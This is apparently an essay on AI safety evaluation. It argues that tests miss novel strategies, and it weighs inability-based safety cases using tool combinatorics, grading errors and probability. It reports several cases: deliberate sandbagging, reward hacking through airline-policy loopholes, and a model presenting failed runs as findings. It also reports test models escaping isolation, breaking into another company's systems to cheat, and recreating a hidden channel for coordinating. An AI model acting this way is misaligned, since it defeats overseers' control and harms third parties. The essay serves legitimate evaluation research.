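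These scores are evidence that the models of the time were poor at this kind of reasoning, but only weak evidence that algorithms are incapable of it. GPT-5.2 wrote the answers when it compiled the list, so a program had already derived each correct use. The researchers tried to remove tasks with more than one good solution, but a model that found a workable use they had missed would still have been marked wrong. By the end of 2026, none of the ten models was among the leading ones.

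Roli and colleagues could reply that neither test involves a truly new affordance, because the researchers supplied the objects and already knew the answers. This is a fair objection to the tests, but their own standard for novelty is so strict that it is hard to see what could meet it. They accept that a deep-learning system has no explicit list of categories, but argue that its categories are implicit in its training and in the goals its designers chose. A large language model's training covers much of what people have written about objects and their properties. If everything that follows from this knowledge counts as already there, a use the model suggested would not be new even if no human had ever thought of it. By the same standard, the tractor's inventors only recombined what they knew about engines and rigid objects.

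They also consider the objection that observers might be unable to tell a sophisticated imitation of agency from the real thing, and they acknowledge that their argument "may be of no practical importance" in that case. They answer that their account of living agents explains more than the alternative does. That may matter to a biologist, but an evaluator has to worry about a harmful route whether a system found it by insight or by imitation.

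The robot story also conflicts with a later paper. Kauffman and Roli say that the robots could not have predicted the use of the dent, but in their story the robots exploit it once it exists and add it to their control programs. A year later, Roli and colleagues deny that robots can exploit new affordances at all. They argue that a robot trying to open a coconut might happen to knock it against the engine block, but would have no way of knowing which of its random movements had brought it closer to success. The earlier position is more plausible, because evolution also starts from unplanned variations, and both papers credit it with discovering new uses. AI systems have also reached goals by routes their designers had not foreseen.

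*IDEAFix* (2026) cites studies in which language models gave very similar ideas across different prompts and contexts. An evaluator who automates the search for harmful uses by asking a model for a hundred of them may therefore get much the same list after rewording the request.

### How quickly combinations outgrow a list

Even if nobody ever invented another tool, the ways of combining existing ones would soon outgrow any list. Suppose a developer connects a model to 50 tools, such as a web browser, a calendar and an email account. The number of ways to use four different tools in order is

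50 × 49 × 48 × 47 = 5,527,200.

The order matters because reading a private file and then sending an email is different from sending the email first. With n tools, there are n! / (n − k)! ordered sequences of k different tools, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. For 50 tools, a tester who checked one sequence every second without stopping would need 64 days to check every sequence of four and about eight years to check every sequence of five.

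This still counts tools rather than what someone can do with them, which is what matters. If each tool had only three uses, there would be 447,703,200 sequences of four, and checking them would take about 14 years. Qian and colleagues found far more than three uses for most household objects.

Testers don't need to check every sequence, since most would be pointless. Suppose every harmful sequence ends with the same tool, perhaps one that sends money. Only 49 × 48 × 47 = 110,544 sequences end with this bottleneck. The tester could check these in 31 hours, or the developer could require a person to approve every payment. Both safeguards depend on every harmful sequence ending with that tool. If the model can also persuade a user to send the money, the tester will have skipped many harmful sequences.

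Adding one more tool to the original 50 creates 470,400 new sequences of four that no earlier test could have covered. This is a good reason to follow Sharkey and colleagues' advice to repeat an audit when a system gains access to something new. But people can also carry out steps for which no developer has connected a tool. The chatbot at the baking show had no tool for entering competitions, so the beginner filled in the form by hand.

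## Novel strategies and how they differ from other things a test can miss

The beginner who entered the rye biscuit class used a novel strategy, meaning a method the test's designers had not foreseen for reaching a goal. The goal itself can be familiar, as winning a prize was to the baking committee. The strategy can come from the model, its user or both together, and it may be harmless.

### New to whom

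People also call a strategy novel when it was absent from the model's training data, or when nobody has used it before. A strategy can surprise testers without being new in either sense. For example, a retired baker might have won prizes for decades by entering neglected classes, and boasted about it in a parish newsletter. If the chatbot's training data included that newsletter, the strategy was not new in either sense, but the committee still failed to anticipate it.

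Conversely, a model can produce a result that is new to the world by a route its testers have already described. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 problems in theoretical physics whose answers, as far as they knew, nobody had published. Contributors often took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it enough that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. For one problem, they also wrote down the steps they expected a solver to take: find an earlier paper about a five-dimensional version, adapt its equations to four dimensions, write a program to solve them and work out the answer from the results.

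Outsiders can rarely search a model's training data, so it is hard to establish whether a strategy is new to the model. Chandra and colleagues found that most models did about as well without web search as with it, and inferred that the leading ones had memorised large parts of the physics literature. A model that has memorised that much could surprise a tester with a method from a paper the tester had never read. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, suggest that a language model also trained on genetic data might spot biological threats that people miss.

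For an evaluator, the most useful standard for judging novelty is what the testers expected, because they plan the test around it. If the committee had foreseen the biscuit strategy, it could have added a task for it, whether or not anyone had tried the strategy before. But a strategy can be novel to one team and routine to another, so anyone who calls a strategy novel should say whose expectations it defied. Once testers have seen a strategy, they may wrongly remember having expected it. A list of expected strategies, written before the test, would settle whether they had.

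The testers also need to decide how different a route must be to count as novel. Posting the entry form on Tuesday instead of Monday is not a new strategy. One sensible rule is to count a route as novel if knowing about it would have led the testers to change their tasks, marking or safeguards.

A test does not always miss a novel strategy. Chandra and colleagues marked only the final numbers, so a sound method that nobody had expected would have earned full credit. Testers who compare a model's actions with an expected sequence could mark the same method wrong. The marking makes no difference if no task gives the strategy a chance to appear, as in the biscuit example.

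### Other ways to miss an ability

Testers can overlook an ability for several other reasons, and each calls for a different response.

| What the testers missed | Did they have a task for it? | Could the model do it at the time? | What might have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ability they failed to draw out | Yes | Yes | Better prompts, tools and software, or more attempts |
| An ability the model held back | Yes | Yes | Further training on correct answers |
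| An ability that appeared in a later model | Perhaps | No | Testing the later model |
| An ability seen only in unusual settings | Usually not | Yes | Watching the model in other settings |
| A novel strategy | Not for that route | Often | A search for routes that nobody had listed |

The best-known case of under-elicitation dates from 2024. In CyberSecEval 2, a set of cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo succeeded on 5% of the tasks that involved exploiting buffer overflows, which are flaws that let a program write beyond the memory set aside for it. As Barnett and Thiergart recount, a project called Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software around a model that supplies tools and organises its work. The model succeeded on 71% of the tasks at the first attempt and on all of them when it had several attempts. The goal and the type of flaw were the same throughout,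 so the original testers had tested for the right capability but with inadequate scaffolding.

GPT-4 Turbo is long out of date, but testers of newer models can make the same mistake. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody has a principled way to tell whether a test has revealed everything a model can do. A model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might learn the missing skills from material in its prompt.

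Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, can produce the same low score for a different reason. Barnett and Thiergart describe a possible case in which a model detects that it is taking a hacking test and does badly on purpose. Testers might overcome this by training the model further on correct answers until it stops holding back. That could work for known software flaws, but trainers would have no correct answers for a type of flaw that nobody has discovered. A novel strategy that a model was also concealing would therefore be especially hard to find.

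A low score can be accurate for the model tested but understate what the next model can do. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tests models on the strategy video game *Slay the Spire*. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Better elicitation might have raised the earlier scores somewhat, but a longer list of tasks would not have revealed an ability that did not exist yet, so the main remedy is to test each new model.

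Models have other abilities that rarely appear in ordinary tests. Two examples come from the base version of GPT-4, which had learned to continue text but had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. When the researcher Eric Drexler tried it as a writing aid, it repeatedly identified him as the author of the text he was working on. In another case, a programmer gave the model two draft paragraphs of a blog post. After about two rounds, it produced a link to where she kept her drafts, and the link included her name.

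These are anecdotes, and a well-published author is easier to recognise than most people. But they suggest why a standard test might miss such an ability. Testers usually ask an assistant a specific question, and developers train assistants not to make bold guesses. An assistant may therefore decline to name an author that the base model would name.

Identifying an author is an ability, and it becomes part of a strategy when somebody uses it to achieve a goal. Suppose testers worry about online fraud and expect fraudsters to build fake websites. A fraudster might instead link a victim's anonymous account to their real name and use what the account reveals to win their trust. The testers anticipated this kind of harm but not this way of causing it.

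One incident can belong to more than one row of the table, because better scaffolding may reveal a novel strategy for the first time. Showing the testers a record of the run helps to separate under-elicitation from novelty. They under-elicited if they recognise the method and wish they had got the model to use it, whereas the method was novel to them if they had no idea it existed.

### Right answers that were marked wrong

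The clearest recent example comes from τ2-bench, a test of customer service. In one scenario, the model plays an airline agent, and a distressed customer asks to change a basic economy booking. The airline does not allow changes to such tickets, so the test's designers expected the model to refuse. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reports that the model instead proposed upgrading the customer to a higher cabin and then changing the flights, since any passenger could pay for an upgrade and passengers in higher cabins could change their flights. The test scored this as a failure because its designers had not anticipated it.

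This fits the definition well. The goal of getting the customer onto different flights and both rules were in the scenario from the start, and only the combination was unexpected. It may not have been new to the world, since people who deal with airline tickets every day have good reason to look for such combinations. Someone using this scenario to measure whether a model can get around a restriction would have recorded the model's success as a failure.

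It is less clear whether the model deserved full marks. Anthropic calls the solution legitimate, but adds that in other contexts a clever path around an intended constraint could count as reward hacking, which means satisfying the wording of a goal in a way its designers did not intend. The model's system card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.5*, describes a second loophole, in which the model treated cancelling and rebooking as different from changing a booking. An airline that sells cheap tickets on the condition that nobody changes them would probably object to both. The strategy was novel either way, because the definition depends on what the testers foresaw, not on whether they would have approved.

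Most rejected answers have more ordinary explanations than a novel strategy. According to Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original version of the airline test, 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults, including wrong answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. A tester who finds a surprising failure in a test like this should check the task for faults before concluding that the model found a novel strategy.

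Physics tests have had similar problems. In TheoPhysEval, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of the 50 problems when it could search the web. Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several more of its answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had contributed those problems, they found that the experts' solutions contained subtle mistakes and the model's answers were correct. This is not evidence of a novel strategy, because the model may have used exactly the method the experts had in mind and made fewer errors.

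Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine apparent failures on six sets of physics questions. On the three sets drawn from public sources, the physicists attributed 148 of 152 cases to faulty questions, reference solutions or marking, and four to the model. In one case, the model's answer for the tension in a rope was automatically marked zero. The model gave P / (3√6), where P is the weight of a ball, and the reference answer was √6P / 18, which is what you get by multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6.

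OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13% on one of these sets before corrections and about 95% after, although the physicists had also removed 26 of the set's 100 questions. The share of faulty cases is high partly because they looked only at questions the model had apparently failed every time. All six sets accept any derivation that leads to the right final answer, so the rejected answers are weak evidence about unexpected routes. They do show how often an answer marked wrong can be right, and how many ordinary grading mistakes somebody may have to sort through to find one case like the airline's.

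### Surprising abilities and surprising routes

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design proteins, work that biologists usually do with specialised models. In laboratory tests, 35 of 322 proteins (about 11%) based on GPT-6.2's designs attached to their intended targets (Linford, 2026, *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*). Specialised models still helped by supplying sequences and choosing candidates.

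This was a surprising ability for a general-purpose model, but OpenAI had set out to test it, so using the model this way was not a novel strategy to OpenAI's testers. It could have been novel to an evaluator who had tested only specialised models because they assumed that anyone designing a protein would need one. That evaluator would not have foreseen that someone could avoid the supposed bottleneck by asking a general-purpose model.

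Some of the best early examples of unforeseen strategies come from simulated games. In 2019, OpenAI described simulated players that had learned hide-and-seek over many millions of rounds in a space with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters from the boxes. The seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps, and the hiders responded by taking the ramps away. Later, the seekers learned to stand on a box and move it beneath them until they could see into a shelter, which the designers had not known their simulation allowed.

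The designers had rewarded the players for seeing or staying out of sight, without specifying how. They could watch the rounds afterwards, so the strange moves were easy to notice. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that machine-learning systems have long found unexpected shortcuts that technically achieve a goal while violating what their designers intended. CSIS and Stokel-Walker report that in the summer of 2026, models under test at OpenAI and UK AISI acted outside the limits their testers had intended.

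### Evidence that models stick to familiar ideas

Other results suggest that models rarely depart from what people already do. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two that led Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, on tasks drawn from Epoch's own work. People at Epoch graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of an employee, and no model met it on any task. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

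*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which reports on an earlier round of this project, similarly found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on open-ended ones that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An evaluator who asks a model to report surprising behaviour could receive many false findings of this kind.

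Chandra and colleagues formed a similar impression of models in physics. When a problem proves too hard, a good researcher can switch to an easier one that is just as interesting, and they found current models poor at this. Models asked to propose new problems tended to focus on details that a physicist might find dull. Chandra and colleagues say they cannot quantify these observations and that other researchers may have had different experiences.

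This is good evidence against expecting a model to produce many original plans whenever someone gives it a goal. It is weaker evidence against novel strategies, which only need to be unexpected to the testers. The airline solution combined two ordinary rules, and the biscuit strategy took no more imagination than reading a table. A model may also surprise testers by reusing an idea from a field they don't know.

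The standards also differ, because Epoch was looking for work as good as an employee's, while a contestant who wants a prize needs only one approach that works, however clumsy. The models' tendency to rely on their first attempts also matters less when a patient user can reject the first and ask for fifty more. But someone then has to recognise the good idea among them, and the models in Epoch's study were poor judges of their own work.

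Models have shown originality in some fields. Chandra and colleagues report that AI had solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but that models working alone had not yet made a notable breakthrough in physics. Mathematicians can check a proof whatever approach it uses, so an unexpected argument does not count against the model. Evaluators of dangerous abilities seldom have such a reliable check.

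### How often novel strategies occur

The cases show that AI systems sometimes reach goals by routes their testers had not foreseen, and that testers have marked at least one such success as a failure. They do not show how often this happens, because people rarely publish papers reporting that a model did what everyone expected.

The number of published cases depends on four things:

published cases = N × s × d × r

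Here N is the number of test runs, s is the share of runs that contain a novel strategy, d is the chance that somebody notices one, and r is the chance that they publish it. Suppose 1% of 10,000 runs contain a novel strategy, which makes 100 cases. If people notice 5% of these and publish a fifth of what they notice, the public hears of one. At the same rates of noticing and publishing, the public would also hear of one if only 0.01% of a million runs contained a novel strategy. A reader who knows only about the published case cannot tell these two shares apart, even though they differ by a factor of 100.

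Novel strategies can seem more common than they are because striking stories spread. They can also seem rarer than they are, because a run is recorded as an ordinary failure when the scoring rejects an unexpected solution and nobody reads the transcript. Developers have reasons to report some stories over others. Anthropic described the airline case in a product announcement as an example of the creative problem solving its customers valued, but did not say how many runs it occurred in.

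UK AISI found 19 actions outside the intended scope of its cybersecurity test, in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%), Stokel-Walker reports. That rate can't be assumed to hold for other tests. Seventeen of the 19 actions came from one of the seven models, and the institute had deliberately turned off the developers' safety filters and allowed internet access. It had also set up some of the prompts wrongly. An action can also be out of scope without being a novel strategy, since testers forbid many actions because they foresee them.

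Published reports of looking for such behaviour and not finding it are even rarer. Chandra and colleagues ran their physics problems without internet access, used an automated analysis to check whether any model had escaped from its closed environment, and found no instances. The result is useful, but it covers only one kind of behaviour, on calculations that did not require a model to escape.

Researchers could estimate how often models take unexpected routes by writing down the routes they expect, reading a random sample of transcripts and publishing the number of unexpected routes, even if it is zero. The sample would have to include successes as well as failures. For four of their six question sets, Ansari and colleagues examined only the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed on every attempt. If the model had reached a correct answer by a method no physicist had thought of,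 it would have received full marks, and nobody would have had a reason to check how it got there.

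## Does failing every test show that a model is safe?

Suppose testers have fixed their scoring errors, drawn out everything a model can do on each task and read the transcripts, and the model still fails every test. For some years, developers released models largely because of results like this. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, from early 2025, Lawrence Chan of METR says companies implicitly relied on low scores to justify release. For example, a model that does badly on a biology quiz seems unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon.

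Concluding that a model is safe because it fails every test is an inability argument, which holds that a system is safe because it could not cause serious harm even without safeguards. Developers can use one in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Anthropic no longer relies on inability for known biological weapons but still does for new ones, where a strategy that evaluators did not list could matter most.

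Barnett and Thiergart argue that, with current methods, failing a list of tests cannot show that a model is safe. Shevlane and colleagues had made a shorter version of the point in 2023, calling evaluation necessary but not sufficient and warning developers not to trust it too much. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Evaluators test a model only for the threats on their list.
2. The list omits some routes to serious harm.
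3. Failing a proxy task shows that a model is unable to cause a harm only if every route to that harm needs the skill the task measures.
4. Nothing else in the evaluation limits what the model could do by the routes missing from the list.
5. Failing every test therefore does not show that the model is safe.

The model may be harmless, but evaluators can't treat the results as showing safety unless they can rule out a route that the tests missed. A missed route matters only if it doesn't depend on the skills they tested. If the baking committee had forgotten a class for bread rolls, a chatbot that knew nothing about bread would have been little help there either. The rye biscuits were a problem because a beginner could win with them without being good at bread.

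### Tests that turn up something else

Evaluators often do more than work through a list of tests. Shevlane and colleagues recommend adversarial testing, in which researchers search for cases where a model does something worrying. An ordinary test can also expose behaviour that its designers didn't intend to measure. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models taking an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They reached the internet and broke into systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

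Evaluators therefore have good reason to watch what a model does as well as its score. The first premise is true only of evaluations that rely on fixed tasks. But finding one unlisted route doesn't show how many remain, and evaluators have no reason to look further when a model fails its tests and behaves unremarkably.

### Whether attackers would find what evaluators missed

For human misuse, a threat list doesn't have to be complete, because a route that no attacker finds does no harm. Evaluators only need to be better than attackers at finding routes. This is a better objection to the second premise than claiming that the list is complete, which is hard to defend. Barnett and Thiergart accept this argument in principle, and they think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs, who have less money and expertise.

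However, they think it extremely likely that current evaluations miss important routes. States can employ their own specialists, and much of what they can do is secret, so evaluators don't know how skilled they must be to match them. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) adds that governments may keep some attack methods secret, and suggests that developers work with national cybersecurity authorities. If someone publishes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), attackers can retrain the model, which leaves evaluators with little advantage over them.

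The number of people looking for a route also matters. If 20 evaluators each have an independent 5% chance of thinking of a particular route, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If 100 would-be attackers each have only a 0.1% chance, the chance that at least one finds it is under 10%, so the evaluators are much more likely to find it than the attackers. But if 10,000 ordinary users each have the same 0.1% chance, about ten of them will find the route, and any of the ten might post it online, where attackers could copy it.

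The objection is therefore strongest for harms that few people want to cause, through methods that ordinary users are unlikely to discover and publish. It is much weaker for harms such as online fraud, which attracts many people who can learn from one another. Barnett and Thiergart note that a state might not use a model that knows less than its own specialists. That could change if the model had abilities the specialists lacked, or made attacks cheap enough to carry out on an unprecedented scale.

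### Steps that every route needs

Evaluators might not need a complete list of routes to a harm if every route passed through the same bottleneck. CSIS describes this using gates and ladders. A gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular person or group. A high gate means the harm is hard for them to achieve, regardless of how severe it would be. The ladder is whatever they can use to reach the gate, such as expertise, money, equipment, materials and access. A trained biologist or a government already has many of the rungs, and AI can add some of the missing ones.

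AI can't supply everything a person needs to cause harm. A model can explain how to enrich uranium or write propaganda, but it can't supply centrifuges, fissile material, or an audience that trusts the author. If every route to a nuclear weapon needs fissile material and the person using the model can't get any, even an ingenious strategy that nobody listed will fail.

This is the best answer to the problem of missing routes, because it covers routes that nobody has named. But when the bottleneck is a material, the test results add little. Even a model with full marks in nuclear physics could not give an ordinary person a bomb, because fissile material is controlled. Test results matter more when the bottleneck is a skill, because a model that has the skill can remove the bottleneck.

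Evaluators also have to show that every route really does need the supposed bottleneck, including routes nobody has thought of. Physics supports that claim for fissile material, but the claim that only a world-leading specialist could design a new weapon relies much more on how people have done such work so far. Shevlane and colleagues point out that a user can supply a skill the model lacks, or get it from other people or another AI system. Even in the baking show, where an oven is the most obvious bottleneck, someone without one could enter biscuits bought in a shop.

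CSIS considers the bottleneck argument strongest for nuclear weapons and weakest for cyberattacks, which people can carry out entirely online. Biology falls in between. In August 2026, researchers reported using AI models trained on genomes to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 and recovered 16 working viruses. The work took experts, specially trained models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory testing, so it does not suggest that a beginner could do the same. But a well-equipped laboratory or a skilled insider might already have most of these resources.

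Some bottlenecks also need maintenance. Screening orders for synthetic DNA can stop a digital design from becoming a physical virus, but only if suppliers carry it out and the rules are kept current. According to CSIS, an update to the American screening framework was due in August 2025 and was still unfinished a year later.

### Inability arguments on paper

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) outlines a simple way for a developer to argue that a model is unable to cause serious harm. The developer divides the overall claim into capability "red lines" and provides evidence that the model has not crossed any of them. The paper offers this only as an illustration and does not claim that such a case would be sound.

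Goemans and colleagues developed a more detailed template for cyber risk. The developer breaks the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk into smaller claims, until each is specific enough to support with evidence. At several points, the developer must also claim that the breakdown omits nothing important. The template includes "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might fail despite the evidence for it.

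In one of its threat models, an AI system helps someone with some technical knowledge but no hacking expertise to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the system cannot raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. One set of hacking exercises serves as a proxy for finding flaws, and another for exploiting them. Falling short on either set is supposed to be enough to dismiss the threat, presumably because the attacker needs both skills. But an attacker who buys information about a flaw from another hacker only needs to exploit it.

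To cope with an incomplete list of threat models, Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test at least the "easiest" ones, meaning those that require the least sophisticated abilities. If a system can't help with these, it is unlikely to help with anything harder. This reasoning also covers unlisted attacks, as long as they are harder than the easiest attack on the list. But a novel strategy may be attractive because it is easier, just as the beginner with the rye biscuits avoided almost everything that makes it hard to win a bread class.

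Goemans and colleagues also divide all cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones, but only the conventional attacks get tests. They accept that it may be impossible to foresee the relevant novel threats. For these, they rely on watching for new attacks after release, revising the safety case and, in an emergency, taking the system offline. They acknowledge that harm could arrive before the developer reacts, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. In their conclusion, they describe uncertainty about completeness as "perhaps the core challenge" for AI safety cases.

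In 2024, they could say that no release of a language model had led to a novel cyberattack. The escape at OpenAI makes that less reassuring, although it happened during a test. It also may not have been novel in their sense, because hackers were exploiting previously unknown flaws long before AI could. The template still supports Barnett and Thiergart on the main point, since even a careful inability argument needs more than its tests to address attacks that nobody foresaw.

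### Predicting performance on tasks nobody wrote

Test scores are good predictors of how a model will do on similar questions. Barnett and Thiergart say that a model that answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions correctly should do about as well on other questions from the same set. But the tasks a model meets in real use do not come from a standard set. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo has made a similar point for years. In slides for a workshop at NIST, the American standards agency, Hernández-Orallo says that a task score is useful if the conditions of use match those of the test, which is "almost never the case".

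In *Evaluation in artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo (2016) offers an alternative to task-oriented evaluation called ability-oriented evaluation, which describes a system by its cognitive abilities instead of the tasks its designers built it for. According to *Just aware enough* (2026), he holds that task tests suit specialised systems, while general systems call for tests of ability. If ability tests work, evaluators could predict how a model would do on a task that nobody had written. That would be a serious objection to the claim that evaluation results place no limit on what a model could do by routes the tests don't list.

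Hernández-Orallo and others have since built a system that makes such predictions. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) defines 18 scales of difficulty. Eleven measure general demands such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, five measure areas of knowledge, and the other two measure how unusual a question is and how long it takes. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above.

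GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions, drawn from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, on every scale. Five people rated a sample and then agreed on a common set of ratings, and GPT-4o's ratings were close to theirs. The researchers gave all the questions to 15 language models and looked at how each model's success fell as the demands rose. For each scale, they used only the questions on which no other demand was higher, and fitted a curve of roughly this form:

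P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

Here d is the demand of the question, a is the model's ability and k is the steepness of the curve. When the demand equals the ability, the model has a 50% chance of success. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. If k were 1, it would succeed on about 79% of level 3 science questions and 33% of level 5 questions, provided the other demands were low.

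The scales help explain results that otherwise look contradictory. A small DeepSeek reasoning model scored 90.5% on one test of mathematical reasoning and 13.3% on another. Its quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning abilities were between 4.2 and 4.5 on the scales. A typical question on the first test required no more than level 2 in any of these abilities, while questions on the second often required level 4 or 5.

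To predict results on individual questions, the researchers trained a simple statistical model on the demand ratings and each language model's record of success and failure. They compared it with a fine-tuned language model that read the questions directly, and with a method that used only an average of the words in each question. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a question the model gets right receives a higher predicted chance of success than one it gets wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) gave these averages in an earlier version of the study:

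| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Average of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Tasks left out of the training data | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Whole benchmarks left out | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The demand ratings hold up better than the other methods when the questions are unfamiliar, which is impressive. The predicted probabilities were also close to the actual success rates, differing by about four percentage points on average on new benchmarks. But the rankings got worse, especially for the reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, the ranking score fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks.

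For very weak models, these measurements meet Barnett and Thiergart's objection. The lowest-scoring model in the study, Babbage-002, got about 10% of the questions right. An evaluator doesn't need a full list of threats to conclude that a model with low ability on every scale is unlikely to be much help with anything difficult. The objection still applies to strong models. The best of the 15 models succeeded fairly often even at level 5, so the scales did not show the limits of what those models could do. The researchers acknowledge that they had few questions this hard and propose extending the scales.

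A forecast for these models also doesn't tell an evaluator which tasks matter, because someone has to describe a task before GPT-4o can rate its demands. The baking committee could have rated "find a neglected class in twenty years of results" and learned that the chatbot would probably manage it, but to write that description, someone would already have had to think of the unlisted use. Ability profiles could then help by sorting a long list of suggested uses by whether a model could probably manage them.

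A model's abilities are also uneven, so weakness on one scale does not limit the others. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) summarises the finding that models' strengths vary with their size, family and method of reasoning. A small reasoning model may know little chemistry but reason well, and a user with a textbook can supply the chemistry. An attacker's chance of success depends on what the attacker and the model can do together, which a profile of the model alone does not measure.

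The tests also barely covered some abilities that matter for serious harm. They contained few tasks in which a model had to act and adapt over many steps, and only about 300 questions that were useful for measuring how well a model understands people's beliefs and intentions. A persistent attacker who can recognise a success may not need a high success rate, because a 5% chance per attempt gives a 92% chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts.

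### Whether the argument proves too much

No test can prove that a danger is absent. Engineers can't try every combination of vehicles on a bridge, but nobody concludes from this that all bridges are unsafe. If an argument from incomplete testing implies that every product ever tested is unsafe, something is wrong with the argument.

In their proposal for regulation, Barnett and Thiergart want the assumptions behind an evaluation to hold "with very high probability", which is a lower standard than proof. Tests of a bridge can meet that standard because engineers know what the bridge is for and understand the forces on it. A safety case likewise covers a given use in a given setting. A typical language model has no such narrow use, since many people can ask it for almost anything.

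Engineers also allow for surprises by leaving a margin. A bridge that has to carry 10 tonnes might be strong enough for 30. Barnett and Thiergart similarly recommend that developers set their red lines well below the level they believe to be dangerous. This helps if a model is somewhat better at a listed task than its score suggested. It doesn't help if the model finds a route that needs a different skill, because even a very cautious limit on one skill doesn't limit another.

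Failing the tests is still evidence of safety, and a calculation with invented numbers shows how far it can go. Before testing, evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous by a route on their list, a 5% chance that it is dangerous only by an unlisted route, and a 75% chance that it is safe. The tests catch nine in ten models that are dangerous by a listed route and none of those that are dangerous only by an unlisted one. A safe model always fails them. If the model fails everything, the chance that it is dangerous is

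(0.02 + 0.05) / (0.02 + 0.05 + 0.75) ≈ 8.5%.

The tests have cut the risk from 25% to 8.5%, a worthwhile reduction. But even perfect tests of the listed routes would leave a risk of 0.05 / 0.80, or about 6%. To get below that, the evaluators have to learn something about the unlisted routes. If half of the models that are dangerous through unlisted routes needed a skill that the tests measure perfectly, the remaining risk would fall to about 3%.

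The objection is correct that demanding certainty would be unreasonable, but better tests of the same threats still can't remove the risk from other threats. The starting figure of 5% was a guess, and an evaluator who started at 0.1% would have good reason to be satisfied with the test results. The disagreement is largely about how anyone could justify the smaller figure.

### What survives for human misuse

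For human misuse, failing every test can be good evidence of safety if the evaluators have searched more effectively than attackers could and the attackers can't retrain the model. The evidence is stronger if the harm also requires something that neither the model nor the attacker can get, as it does when a beginner wants a nuclear weapon. Someone who wants to defraud strangers online may need little more than a computer, so evaluators have to rely much more on their own search.

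These conditions can also change after the tests. Someone may publish better methods of eliciting a model's abilities, sell a missing ingredient or steal the weights. A developer that keeps control of a model can respond by adding safeguards or withdrawing it, but Goemans and colleagues point out that a developer can't take back published weights, because other people can go on copying them. A developer that publishes weights therefore has to anticipate more of these changes in its safety case from the start.

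Barnett and Thiergart's conclusion is therefore too sweeping if readers take it to dismiss every inability argument about misuse. They allow for such arguments themselves and mainly criticize how evaluators currently make them. To complete the argument, a developer whose model failed the tests still has to explain why attackers would do no better than its testers, or what would stop them if they did.

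### What survives for systems acting on their own

The argument is much stronger for an AI system that might cause harm on its own initiative. Evaluators can no longer compare themselves with human attackers, because they would have to find whatever the system itself could find. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the system might use abilities that people had failed to draw out. It might also cause harm in a way so unlike a human's that it didn't need the skills tested by the proxy tasks. Testing a finished model may also be too late, because a capable system could do damage during training or while its developer was using it internally.

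Bottlenecks still offer some protection. A system with no money, network access or control over machinery has fewer ways to do harm, whatever strategies it has thought of. But a system with enough skill may be able to break through a barrier made of software. OpenAI had isolated the models in its cybersecurity test, and they got out using the same kind of skill the test was measuring.

A timeline cited by CSIS suggests that such a barrier can be hard to maintain. Weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, models in training had accidentally been given some impossible tasks. They used shared infrastructure to coordinate ways of cheating, although nobody had told them to carry out cyber operations. OpenAI discovered the coordination after it caused an outage, fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training. Within days, the models had recreated their communication channel, which they later used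 during the break-in. This was one incident at one company, but it is good evidence that evaluators can't assume isolation will hold against a model with strong hacking skills.

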